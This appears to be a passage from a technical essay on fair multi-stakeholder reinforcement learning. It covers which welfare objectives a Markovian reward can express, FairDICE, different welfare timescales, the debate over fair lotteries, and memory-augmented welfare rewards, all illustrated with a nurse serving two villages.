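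The contours must be parallel as well as straight. Suppose the group ranks policies by village 2's share of all expected care, J₂/(J₁ + J₂). Policies with the same share lie on a straight line, but the lines for different shares fan out from the origin and so aren't parallel. No fixed reward function can therefore express this objective.

A commenter on the forum post about Harsanyi's theorem makes the general point that fairness can single out a point on a flat stretch of the Pareto frontier, the set of attainable returns that no other policy dominates. On such a stretch, a weighted sum either ranks all the points equally or ranks another point above the fair one. One workaround considered in the discussion is to toss a coin first and then build a system that maximises one party's utility or the other's. For the nurse, this would mean tossing a coin to choose between the two villages' reward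 functions, and each village would expect half a day. The commenter objects that the parties have then found the fair outcome themselves, and the system doesn't embody their joint preferences at all. This objection seems right, because the planner has to know that (0.5, 0.5) is the target before choosing the coin.

### Priorities, minimums and thresholds

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four objectives and find that none can be expressed outside a few degenerate cases.

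**Lexicographic priority** ranks policies by the first stakeholder's expected return and uses the second's only to break ties. If village 1 has priority, splitting the day, which gives (0.4, 0.4), ties with visiting village 1 with probability 0.4 and village 2 otherwise, which gives (0.4, 0.6). The second policy should win the tie, so village 2 needs a positive weight, say 0.01 against a weight of 1 for village 1. But then a policy with returns (0.399, 0.601) also beats splitting the day, even though it is worse for village 1. A smaller weight makes such mistakes smaller but doesn't eliminate them. They are harmless in practice in this example, because village 1 never loses more than a hundredth of a day of care and the right policy is still optimal.

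The exceptions are cases where only one reward function matters. A lexicographic objective is expressible if every reward is either trivial (all policies earn the same expected return) or ranks policies in the same or exactly reversed order as the other non-trivial rewards. If the nurse could not split the day, the two villages' expected returns would always add up to 1. Policies that tied for village 1 would then also tie for village 2, so village 1's reward alone would express the objective.

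**The minimum** is expressible if the same stakeholder is worst off under every policy, because that stakeholder's reward is then the only one that counts. There is at least one other exception, although Skalse and Abate present the first as the only one. Suppose stakeholder 2's reward is always twice stakeholder 1's, and expected returns can be positive or negative. Stakeholder 2 is worse off when returns are negative and stakeholder 1 when they are positive, so neither is always worst off. Both rewards still rank policies the same way, so either one expresses the minimum.

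**Counting thresholds** ranks policies by how many stakeholders reach a required level. No fixed reward function can express this objective if some policies meet a threshold and others miss it. The count changes in whole-number steps, but a reward function's score changes smoothly as one policy gradually turns into another. A reward function must therefore either give different scores to some policies with the same count or give every policy the same score.

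**A guarantee** maximises stakeholder 2's expected return once stakeholder 1's expected return reaches a threshold. Below the threshold, it ranks policies by stakeholder 1's return alone. Its contours change direction at the threshold. A fixed reward function can express this objective if the two stakeholders' rewards rank policies identically, if no policy can reach the threshold, or if every policy does. Otherwise, a weighted sum again ties policies that the objective ranks differently. For example, if village 1 must get at least 0.3 expected days, the best policy visits it with probability 0.3 and gives expected returns of (0.3, 0.7). Equal weights make this policy optimal, but they also make it optimal never to visit village 1.

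### Whether the minimum requires memory

Skalse and Abate give an intuition for these results by remarking that a Markovian reward always has a stationary (memoryless) optimal policy, while some group objectives may require a policy that depends on history. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between one unit of reward for stakeholder 1 and one for stakeholder 2. When the objective is the minimum, they suggest, the best choice may depend on how much each has received so far.

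With discounting, memory can't improve the objective as they define it, which is the smaller of the expected returns. Expected returns depend only on the occupancy measure, and Laroche and colleagues proved that every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits an earlier proof of this equivalence to Borkar in 1988.

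In Skalse and Abate's example, the discount factor is 0.9 and the two stakeholders' expected returns add up to 10 under any policy, so the smaller can't exceed 5. Tossing a fair coin at every step gives each stakeholder an expected return of 5 and requires no memory. Strict alternation requires keeping track of whose turn it is, and it gives 5.26 to the stakeholder who goes first and 4.74 to the other.

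*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) provides another route to the same conclusion. It shows that a stationary policy is optimal for a planner who maximises the worst case over a set of possible reward functions, if that set is convex and compact (closed and bounded). All the weighted averages of the stakeholders' rewards form such a set. For any policy, the worst weighted average puts all its weight on whoever is worst off, so the worst case over the set equals the minimum over stakeholders.

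The remark does apply to a planner who cares about the returns stakeholders actually receive. If a nurse tosses a coin each morning for two days to choose which of two villages to visit, one village gets no visit half the time. She can prevent this by remembering where she went on the first day. For expected returns, however, the obstacle is the curvature of the welfare function, which memory does not change.

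### Weights that change during training

A planner who wants to maximise a nonlinear welfare function of expected returns can still use ordinary rewards if those rewards can change during training. This method works for concave welfare functions, in which further gains to a stakeholder count for no more than earlier ones. All the usual fairness criteria for expected returns are concave, including the Nash product once it is written as a sum of logarithms.

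Take a policy with expected returns J₁, …, Jₙ and set each stakeholder's weight to the rate at which welfare rises with that stakeholder's return:

wᵢ = ∂W/∂xᵢ, evaluated at (J₁, …, Jₙ).

Now move a small fraction ε of the way towards another policy with returns J′₁, …, J′ₙ. Welfare changes by about

ε · [w₁(J′₁ − J₁) + … + wₙ(J′ₙ − Jₙ)].

If this is positive for some other policy, the current one can be improved. If it is never positive, the current policy maximises welfare, by concavity. So a policy maximises welfare exactly when it is optimal for the weighted sum whose weights come from its own returns.

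For the sum of logarithms, the weight is wᵢ = 1/Jᵢ. Suppose the nurse visits village 1 with probability 0.8 and village 2 with probability 0.2. The weights are then 1.25 and 5, so the reward favours village 2, and training should shift some probability there. At (0.5, 0.5) the weights are equal and no further shift helps. Each round of training uses a Markovian reward, but no single one of these rewards expresses the objective, which is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem.

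Researchers call problems of this form convex MDPs and often treat them as a game. One player chooses the policy, and the other chooses the weights, putting more weight on stakeholders the policy serves poorly. This approach also works for the minimum, which has no well-defined gradient where two stakeholders tie. In the nurse example, the weights shift towards whichever village is behind, the policy switches to that village, and the weights shift back. The policy may never settle, but its average over many rounds approaches an equal chance for each village. The planner has to deploy that average, because the policy from the last round may visit only one village.

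Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, developed a method of this kind for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and can't try anything out. FairDICE maximises

u₁(J₁) + … + uₙ(Jₙ) − β · D,

where each uᵢ is strictly concave and D measures how far the policy's occupancy measure departs from the data. A larger β keeps the policy closer to behaviour that the data cover. The algorithm learns one extra number per stakeholder, and at the optimum this number equals the gradient weight u′ᵢ(Jᵢ).

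### Why the final weights are not enough

The final weights from such an algorithm do not always work as a fixed reward. Kim, Lee and colleagues give a small counterexample with a single decision and no penalty for departing from data. One action gives the two stakeholders rewards of (1, 4) and the other gives (3, 1). If the agent takes the first action with probability p, the expected returns are 3 − 2p and 1 + 3p, and their product is largest at p = 7/12. The returns are then about (1.83, 2.75), and the weights, one divided by each return, are about 0.545 and 0.364.

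With these weights, the first action scores 0.545 + 4 × 0.364 = 2 and the second scores 3 × 0.545 + 0.364 = 2, so every policy is optimal for the fixed reward. An agent trained on it could always take the second action, which gives a product of 3, while the best possible product is about 5.04.

The two actions tie because, if one scored higher under the final weights, shifting probability towards it would raise welfare, and the policy would not be optimal. So whenever the best policy has to randomise, the final weights must give the same score to the actions it randomises over. The planner can recover the best policy from its final weights only if that policy is the unique optimum for those weights.

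The penalty D removes the tie. Kim, Lee and colleagues repeat the example with β set to 1 and data in which the first action appears 70% of the time. The weights become 0.596 and 0.335, and the best policy takes the first action with probability 0.661. Maximising the weighted sum with these fixed weights, minus the same penalty, gives the same policy, and they prove that this holds in general. A fixed Markovian reward still can't express this objective, because the penalty depends on how often the policy takes each action, and a Markovian reward can't depend on that.

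The first test of the method used a grid of four rooms with three goals, each worth one unit to a different objective. The data were 300 trajectories of an agent moving at random. The reported measures were total return, the sum of logarithms, and Jain's index, which is 1 when all returns are equal and 1/3 when one of three objectives gets everything.

| Policy | Sum of logarithms | Total return | Jain's index |
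|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy that produced the data | −16.10 | 0.024 | 0.710 |
| FairDICE, maximising the sum | −17.33 | 0.086 | 0.500 |
| FairDICE, maximising the Nash product | −10.77 | 0.082 | 0.996 |

The policy that maximises the sum heads for the nearest goal and is less fair than moving at random. Maximising the Nash product nearly equalises the returns and lowers the total by only about 5%, though the loss would be larger if the other goals were much further away.

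Kim, Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment 1,000 times on randomly generated MDPs with 50 states. They added random noise to the weights that FairDICE had found, then trained with the noisy weights held fixed and the penalty still in place. Nash welfare was highest without noise and fell as the noise grew, as their proof predicts.

The largest tests were six simulated robot-control tasks with objectives such as speed and energy use. The competing methods take weights as input, so the researchers tried 30 weightings on each of the five tasks with two objectives and 50 on the task with three. On the two-objective tasks, FairDICE matched or beat the best Nash welfare found by these searches, without searching over weights itself. Its advantage should grow with the number of stakeholders, because a grid of weights grows exponentially with that number, while FairDICE adds one number per stakeholder.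 The planner still has to choose β. Very small values can lead the policy into behaviour that the data don't cover, and performance on a simulated swimmer task fell steadily as β decreased. None of the experiments involved the interests of real people.

FairDICE also requires strictly concave functions, so it can approximate the minimum but not use it directly, and it can't handle a count of thresholds met. For any differentiable objective, Skalse and Abate suggest adjusting the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the group's welfare. By the chain rule, that direction is a sum of the directions that raise each stakeholder's return, with the same gradient weights as before. Without concavity, the procedure can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even when a very different policy would be much better for the group.

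## Applying welfare at each step, over each trajectory, or to expected returns

Skalse and Abate's theorem covers objectives that depend only on the stakeholders' expected returns. A planner can use objectives outside its scope by applying the welfare function earlier, before averaging over trajectories or even before summing rewards over time. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, compare applying welfare at each step, over each trajectory, and to expected returns. Here rₜ is the list of the stakeholders' rewards at step t, and G is the list of their returns along one trajectory.

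| Objective | Formula | Name in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of per-step welfare | E[ Σₜ γᵗ W(rₜ) ] | RSR |
| Expected welfare of returns | E[ W(G) ] | ESR |
| Welfare of expected returns | W( E[G] ) | SER |

If W is a weighted sum, all three formulas give the same number, because one can weight, add and average in any order. For other welfare functions they come apart. With the minimum, generalised Gini welfare and the p-means, the gap always runs the same way:

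sum of per-step welfare ≤ expected welfare of returns ≤ welfare of expected returns.

This is because adding lists can cancel inequalities but never create them. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a minimum of 0, while their sum (1, 1) has a minimum of 1. The first gap comes from inequalities on individual days that cancel over a single run, and the second from inequalities in individual runs that cancel on average.

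The sum of per-step welfare is practical to optimise. Welfare at each step is already a Markovian reward, R(s, a) = W(R₁(s, a), …, Rₙ(s, a)), so any standard algorithm can maximise the sum. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the sum isn't a function of the stakeholders' expected returns.

### The nurse's ten days under the minimum

With W as the minimum, the three objectives score the nurse's policies as follows:

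| Policy | Sum of daily minimums | Expected minimum of returns | Minimum of expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split every day | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Alternate between villages | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Toss a coin every morning | 0 | 3.77 | 5 |
| Toss one coin and stay all ten days | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Always village 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On any day when the nurse visits only one village, the other gets nothing, so the daily minimum is 0. Splitting gives a daily minimum of 0.4. The per-step objective therefore selects splitting every day, which gives the villages (4, 4), even though alternating Pareto-dominates it with (5, 5). Under this objective, alternating also scores no higher than never visiting village 2.

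Other welfare functions fail in the same way as the minimum. Under generalised Gini welfare with weights 0.7 and 0.3, a visit to one village scores 0.3 and a split day scores 0.4. Any p-mean with p below about 0.76 also scores splitting higher. All of these functions rank (5, 5) above (4, 4) when applied to the totals. The mistake comes from applying them to each day separately, which prevents a village's gain tomorrow from offsetting its loss today.

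The single coin toss scores differently under the other two objectives. Each village gets five days of care on average, so the minimum of expected returns is 5, the highest any policy can achieve. But in every run, one village gets ten days and the other none, so the expected minimum of returns is 0. Tossing a coin every morning gives an expected minimum between 0 and 5, because the visits are usually somewhat uneven.

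Expected welfare of returns can also conflict with Pareto dominance, though in a milder sense. Suppose the nurse must take the same action for the whole posting but may choose it by tossing a coin. The coin gives expected returns of (5, 5) and splitting gives (4, 4), so both villages do better in expectation with the coin. But the expected minimum is 4 with splitting and 0 with the coin, so maximising it favours splitting. An objective that averages welfare over trajectories satisfies independence, so by Harsanyi's theorem it must sometimes go against what every stakeholder prefers in expectation if its welfare function is nonlinear. Welfare of expected returns is consistent with those preferences but violates independence.

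A planner can defend choosing splitting over the coin by arguing that a village left without care for ten days is not helped by having had a chance of receiving it. This argument does not work against alternating, because alternating gives each village one more day of care than splitting does in every run.

### When per-step welfare is the right choice

Per-step welfare is right when a loss at one step can't be made up for at another. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car collision. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of the impact, and many light bumps do not add up to one violent crash. If each village had patients who needed treatment every day to stay alive, a nurse who alternated between villages couldn't keep either group alive, and it would be reasonable to maximise the daily minimum.

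Applying welfare at each step can also be right when the state already records how well off people are. Suppose a village's reward each evening is all the care it has received so far, rather than only that day's care, as in a vaccination campaign whose protection lasts. Alternating then produces daily minimums of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, which add up to 25. Splitting every day produces 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 4, which add up to 22. The same welfare function, still applied at each step, now ranks alternating higher because yesterday's visit to village 1 still counts when the nurse visits village 2. A side effect is that care on the first day counts ten times, while care on the last day counts only once. The best schedule is to alternate for eight days and split the last two, which scores 25.2.

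Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, build a whole model of public decision-making on per-step welfare. Their "social Markov decision process" is an MDP whose reward is

r(s, a) = E[ W_q(u₁(s′), …, u_N(s′)) ],

where s′ is the next state of society, uᵢ(s′) is person i's satisfaction with it, and W_q is the p-mean with q in place of p. They call an autonomous agent aligned if and only if it always takes actions that maximise the expected discounted sum of these rewards.

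That definition is sensible if uᵢ(s′) includes a person's health, savings and prospects, because past benefits then carry over. If uᵢ(s′) measures only what the person receives in that period, the definition leads to the nurse's mistake. With q = ½ and each day's care as the utility, visiting one village scores 0.25 and splitting the day scores 0.4, so the "aligned" nurse would split every day. Even with well-chosen utilities, the definition treats two people who take turns being well off as unequal at every step, even if their lives are equally good overall.

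Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a "probably approximately aligned" policy exists, meaning one whose expected welfare is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The policy simulates possible futures with a model of society and asks a random sample of people how satisfied they would be in each. The guarantee assumes that:

- the population, its utilities and the welfare function never change, and utilities stay within fixed bounds;
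- people can judge an entire state of society when asked;
- the agent has finitely many actions, and its model of their effects is accurate enough.

The model must be very accurate. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) must be below ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / 8 when utilities span a range of 1. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the possible range of welfare, the limit is about one eight-millionth. A model of a fair coin would have to estimate the probability of heads to within about 0.025 percentage points. This is a sufficient condition, and a better proof might relax it, but Berdoz and Wattenhofer think it unlikely that such policies could be the primary tool for social decisions. They suggest using the same calculations to veto dangerous actions proposed by another system.

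The guarantee also does not cover the pure minimum, because there may be only one worst-off person, and a random sample of 1,000 from a population of a million would miss that person 99.9% of the time.

### Fair chances and fair outcomes

The usual advice is to choose between the other two objectives based on how often the policy will run. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. A patient who goes through a treatment once cares about their own outcome, not the average patient's, which suggests expected welfare of returns. A commuter who drives to work every day can accept an occasional bad delay if the average journey is short, which suggests welfare of expected returns.

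With several stakeholders, this advice needs a qualification. If the nurse tosses one coin per posting and serves the same two villages for a hundred postings, each village ends up with roughly 500 days of care, and the expected returns describe its outcome fairly well. If every posting serves a new pair of villages, repetition doesn't help the villages that lose their toss. The average is then taken over different villages, and a planner who still wants to maximise welfare of expected returns has to argue that an equal chance is worth something to a village that loses.

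The economist Peter Diamond took that view. His *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's paper of almost the same name, objected to applying independence to social choices. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) restates the example. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. If society is indifferent between A having the good and B having it, independence requires it to be indifferent between giving it to A outright and tossing the coin. Many people think the coin is better because it gives both citizens a chance.

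Under expected welfare of returns, both options score the same for any welfare function that treats A and B alike, because in every case one person ends up with the good and the other without it. The minimum of expected returns is higher for the coin, as it was when the nurse had a single day, and this matches Diamond's judgement.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that lotteries do nothing for fairness. He added that even if they did, artificial ones would be superfluous, because the accidents of birth and life already randomise who gets what. Epstein and Segal quote him asking why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". One of his examples is a policy of randomly reallocating genes by genetic engineering. Hardly anyone would think this fairer than nature's allocation, although it gives everyone an equal chance of every set of genes.

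Epstein and Segal accept the verdict on genes but not the conclusion. They define a preference for lotteries as one that applies only when society is otherwise indifferent between the outcomes. If nature has already held a fair draw, another one adds nothing. This seems right for genes, but it makes the answer depend on when the planner's evaluation starts. If it starts before birth, the planner will regard nature's lottery as having given everyone a chance, whereas a planner who starts today will see only people with unequal prospects. Epstein and Segal acknowledge that their theory doesn't fix the starting time. In an MDP, the planner fixes it by choosing an initial state, and so decides whose earlier bad luck counts.

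They also show what follows from replacing independence with two other conditions. The first is weaker than independence and requires that if two lotteries are equally good, mixing them one-third to two-thirds is as good as mixing them two-thirds to one-third. The second contradicts independence. It requires that if two lotteries are equally good but some people prefer one and some the other, an even toss between them is strictly better than either. Together with continuity and the Pareto principle, these conditions imply that the group's welfare is a quadratic function of expected utilities. For two villages with positive expected returns, the Nash product qualifies, but the minimum doesn't because it violates the first condition.

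Some reasons for drawing lots don't require this theory. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, partly because no other method guards against partiality. A planner who cares only about outcomes can still recommend a lottery if they think it prevents favouritism.

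### Tossing the coin again

Diamond's view faces a harder problem after the coin has landed. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) illustrates it with a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin then reminds his mother that she prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she agrees, the next loser can make the same request, and the tosses could continue forever without either child getting the treat.

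A decision-maker is dynamically consistent if, at each later point, she still wants to carry out the plan she chose at the start. The mother is not dynamically consistent if she accepts consequentialism, which in decision theory is the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The earlier toss is then irrelevant, and she faces her original problem again. If she gives Benjamin the natural answer, that he has had his chance, she rejects consequentialism.

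Epstein and Segal turn this answer into a rule. After the toss, the planner should rank each remaining option by how its complete plan, including the branch that did not happen, ranked at the start. Their example has two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health gives whoever gets it a utility of 10, one unit of money gives 2, and two units give 3. Welfare is the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 7.

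Suppose person 1 wins the health. Keeping to the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24. Giving both units of money to person 2 gives 10 and 3, with a product of 30. A planner who recalculates the product after the win will therefore abandon the plan, and would give both units to person 1 if person 2 had won. But then each person expects (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5 instead of 7, so re-evaluating leaves both worse off in expectation. Under Epstein and Segal's rule, the planner still counts the 50% chance that person 2 had of winning. Keeping to the plan then scores 7 × 7 = 49, and switching after person 1's win scores 6 × 7.5 = 45.

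Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend the mother differently. They suggest that chances are valuable in themselves and have diminishing marginal value, so a half chance of a treat is worth more than half as much as a certain treat. On this view, going back on the result would destroy a benefit she has already given both children. They add that tossing again after Abigail's win would give Benjamin an overall chance of three-quarters and Abigail only one-quarter.

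The three-quarters figure assumes that the mother tosses again only when Benjamin loses. If she tossed again whenever either child complained, their chances would stay equal. That policy fails because it never allocates the treat, so the argument from unequal chances explains only part of what is wrong with tossing again. The argument that a chance is a benefit the mother can destroy explains more, but will persuade only those who already think that losing a fair draw leaves a person better off than never having been in it.

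Many people seem to side with Benjamin. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which most subjects choose fair chances beforehand and switch to the fairer outcome afterwards. In one version, a subject gives all ten blue lottery tickets to household B so that households A and B each have an even chance of a prize. The subject then learns that the winning ticket is blue and can reallocate. Most subjects want to divide the blue tickets equally, which takes away B's certain win and gives A another chance.

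This could be a failure to stick to a plan, or a considered view that different standards apply before and after the draw. To find out which, Andreoni and colleagues examined whether subjects wanted to commit themselves in advance and what they planned to do for each outcome. The results strongly supported the second explanation. This is evidence about what people find fair and doesn't settle what a planner should do, but it suggests that a planner who announces a lottery and honours the result will meet objections from people who approved of the lottery beforehand.

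A planner who uses an MDP can either compute a whole policy once or choose afresh at every step. The linear programme over occupancy measures evaluates complete policies, so a planner who solves it and follows the resulting policy unchanged behaves like the mother who honours the toss. Many learning algorithms instead choose each action based only on what follows it, and these can go wrong when the objective is welfare of expected returns.

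Ding and colleagues study a small example called Space Traders, in which a ship must fly from planet A to planet B and back as fast as possible while succeeding at least 88% of the time. The indirect route is slow but always safe, and the direct route is faster but succeeds 90% of the time. An agent at planet B that considers only the journey home will go direct, because 90% is enough. To keep the whole trip above 88%, it must therefore fly out by the indirect route, for an average time of 19.9. The best policy using these two routes is to fly out direct and return by the indirect route, which also succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5. The right choice at planet B depends on the tenth of ships that never arrived, just as the mother's choice depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

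A planner who wants to keep independence and still value fair procedures can change how outcomes are described. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, shows that if a social state includes how society made the decision, a Harsanyi-style sum is immune to Diamond's criticism. "Abigail has the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail has the treat because her mother chose her", and can be worth more. In an MDP, this could mean making the coin toss an explicit action with its own reward. The planner would then have to decide how much a fair toss is worth and prevent the agent from collecting the reward repeatedly by tossing coins that decide nothing.

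### Limits on more than one timescale

Mertens and colleagues argue that many real problems need several of the objectives at once. Their example is exposure to toxic substances, where a large dose in one day, a high total over a month and a high average over years all do different kinds of harm. Three workers cover three tasks every day for 30 days. A worker's dose is the task's toxicity times one minus the worker's skill, plus some random noise:

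| | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 (skill 0.60) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 (skill 0.2) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The limits are 25 a day and 400 a month. For each limit, a worker scores close to 1 when well below it, one-half when exactly at it and close to 0 when well above it, and the group's welfare is the sum of the three scores. Mertens and colleagues trained one algorithm for each objective and a fourth for the product of all three:

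- With per-step welfare and the daily limit, workers rarely switched, and each stayed on the task that suited their skill.
- With expected welfare of returns and the monthly limit, the workers rotated. All three ended the month near 400, and sometimes went over the daily limit.
- With welfare of expected returns, workers 1 and 2 rotated and stayed below 400, while worker 3 took the excess.
- With the combined objective, worker 3 did the most toxic task even more often.

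This is partly because, ignoring noise, no schedule can keep all three workers within the monthly limit of 400. Dividing each worker's daily dose by one minus their skill gives values that add up to 105 however the work is assigned, or 3,150 over 30 days. Three workers at exactly 400 would account for only 3,100. The most even schedule gives each worker about 406.

The arithmetic also casts doubt on the comparison between the objectives. Without noise, the two monthly objectives are the same for any fixed schedule, and three simple schedules score as follows:

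| Schedule | Monthly doses | Daily-limit score | Monthly-limit score | Combined product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker on the task that suits their skill | 525, 300, 240 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 10.9 |
| Doses as even as possible | 406, 406, 406 | 2.7 | 1.40 | 5.3 |
| Worker 3 always on task 1, others share the rest | 131, 210, 1,680 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 7.8 |

Sacrificing worker 3 gives a higher monthly score than the even schedule, so the balanced policy that the second algorithm found does not maximise that algorithm's objective. Sacrificing worker 3 does not maximise the combined product either, which is higher when everyone stays on the task that suits them. These rankings hold after a rough allowance for noise. The four policies therefore differ at least partly because the training methods differ. Mertens and colleagues ran each method only three times and present the experiment as an illustration.

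The planner sacrifices one worker more because of the shape of the scores than because of where the planner applies them. Once a worker is far above the limit, further exposure barely lowers that worker's score, so the planner does better by concentrating the harm on one person. A planner who maximised the lowest of the three monthly scores would choose the even schedule.

The broader claim made by Mertens and colleagues doesn't depend on their experiment. Keeping each worker on the suitable task respects the daily limit, apart from noise, but gives worker 1 a total dose of 525 over the month. To keep worker 1 within the monthly limit of 400, someone else has to do task 1 on at least nine days, at a dose of 28 or 56, which breaks the daily limit. A planner who enforces only one limit won't notice that the other is broken. Mertens and colleagues see the same structure in radiotherapy, where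 clinicians spread the treatment over sessions to protect healthy organs but need the total dose to be large enough to kill the tumour. A company that fills orders has a similar problem, because its costs depend on the average waiting time and its reputation on the few customers who wait longest.

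## Adding memory so that nonlinear welfare can be rewarded step by step

A reward that represents the expected welfare of returns usually has to depend on the past. If the state records the relevant history, that reward becomes Markovian and standard algorithms can maximise it.

### Paying for each change in welfare

Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the stakeholders' running totals, which start at zero, and add x to the state. When an action in state s gives the stakeholders the rewards r, their totals become x + r and the agent receives

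W(x + r) − W(x),

the change in welfare that the action causes. This payment depends only on the augmented state (s, x) and the action, so it is a Markovian reward. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, call the result a welfare-augmented MDP.

Write x(t) for the totals after t steps. Over T steps the payments are

[W(x(1)) − W(x(0))] + [W(x(2)) − W(x(1))] + … + [W(x(T)) − W(x(T − 1))].

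In this telescoping sum, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only W(x(T)) − W(x(0)) remains. The final totals x(T) are the returns G, and W(x(0)) is the same for every policy, so maximising the expected sum of the step-by-step rewards also maximises E[W(G)]. The only condition is that W is finite at zero. The sum of logarithms isn't, so planners who use it add a small constant to each total.

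For a nurse who alternates between the villages, the payments are:

| Day | Visit | Totals afterwards | Payment under the minimum | Payment under the Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Village 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Village 2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Village 1 | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Village 2 | (2, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | Village 2 | (5, 5) | 1 | 5 |
| Sum | | | 5 | 25 |

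When welfare is the minimum, the rewards add up to 4 for splitting every day and 0 for staying in village 1. The three schedules therefore rank correctly, which they do not under per-step welfare.

The minimum needs less memory than two totals. Write d = x₁ − x₂ for the difference between them. Subtracting x₂ from both terms of the payment leaves the payment unchanged, so

min(x₁ + r₁, x₂ + r₂) − min(x₁, x₂) = min(d + r₁, r₂) − min(d, 0),

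and the right-hand side contains only d and today's rewards. After ten days there are 66 possible pairs of totals but only 21 possible differences. The same shortcut works for generalised Gini welfare, because giving everyone one extra day raises it by exactly one. It fails for the Nash product, where a visit to village 1 earns whatever village 2's total happens to be: 1 at (1, 1) and 4 at (4, 4).

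The best policy may also depend on the date. In a nine-day posting, the nurse should alternate between villages for eight days and split the last day, which gives each village 4.4 days. When the totals are equal, splitting the day is a good choice only on the last day.

### Discounting and the price of memory

If the planner discounts returns, the running totals must be discounted too. After t steps the agent's reward becomes W(x + γᵗr) − W(x), and the state has to include either t or γᵗ. Stakeholders who discount at different rates each need a separate running discount. The agent's rewards still telescope, but only if they are summed without further discounting.

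Discounting the payments again can change the ranking. When welfare is the minimum, a nurse who alternates receives her payment on the second day of each pair, while a nurse who splits receives something every day. If the training algorithm discounts the payments by a further factor below 2/3 per day, splitting ranks higher. Siddique and colleagues' published training procedure applies γ to both the totals and the payments, so its payments add up to final welfare only when γ = 1.

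The main drawback of adding memory is that it increases the number of states. If a nurse spends each day in one of ten villages, there are about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ possible lists of the total days spent in each village by the end of the year. The planner also has to measure every stakeholder's reward while the policy is running, not only during training.

Adding memory does not help a planner who wants to maximise the welfare of expected returns. Siddique and colleagues state this as their goal and criticise earlier work for using expected welfare, but their theorem, the telescoping sum above, yields expected welfare.

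### How hard the problem becomes with many stakeholders

A memoryless policy can lose almost all of the achievable welfare, as an example from Fan and colleagues shows. First, one of n stakeholders, drawn uniformly at random, receives 1. The agent then reaches the same state whoever was drawn, and must choose one stakeholder to leave out while all the others receive 1. An agent that remembers the draw leaves out the stakeholder who already has 1, so everyone ends with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. A memoryless agent leaves out the right stakeholder with probability 1/n. Otherwise someone ends with 0, which makes the geometric mean 0. Its expected welfare is therefore 1/n however it randomises, or 0.1 for ten stakeholders.

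Even with memory, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare in every MDP unless P = NP. Fan and colleagues prove this from the known hardness of dividing m indivisible items among n people who value them differently, so that the Nash product is as large as possible. They build an MDP that presents the items one at a time, where action i gives the current item to person i. Each trajectory corresponds to a complete allocation with the same Nash welfare, so a fast and accurate planner for MDPs would also solve the allocation problem.

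This MDP has one state per item, one action per person and no chance events, so the difficulty comes entirely from the totals. The Nash product of expected returns, which depends only on occupancy measures, is much easier to maximise.

### Welfare Q-learning

Fan and colleagues also propose a practical algorithm with no such guarantee. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table that estimates, for each state and action, the total reward that will follow. Welfare Q-learning stores a list of n estimates in each cell, Q(s, a), with one for each stakeholder. With totals x after t steps, the agent does the following:

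1. It takes the action a that maximises W(x + γᵗQ(s, a)), or occasionally a random action.
2. It observes the rewards r and the next state s′.
3. It finds the action a* that maximises W(γQ(s′, a*)), ignoring the totals.
4. It moves Q(s, a) a small fraction of the way towards r + γQ(s′, a*).
5. It adds γᵗr to the totals.

The agent considers the past when it acts but not when it learns, so its table estimates what would happen if it ignored the past from the next step on.

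The nurse's problem shows that, despite its memory, the algorithm can make the same mistake as per-step welfare. Suppose W is the minimum and there is no discounting. On the last day, splitting is the only action whose own rewards have a positive minimum, so the algorithm fills in the table as if she will split that day. Working backwards, it does the same for every day after the first. On day 1, visiting one village would then give a final minimum of 3.6 and splitting would give 4, so she splits. Splitting wins the same comparison every morning, and she ends with (4, 4), although alternating would have given (5, 5).

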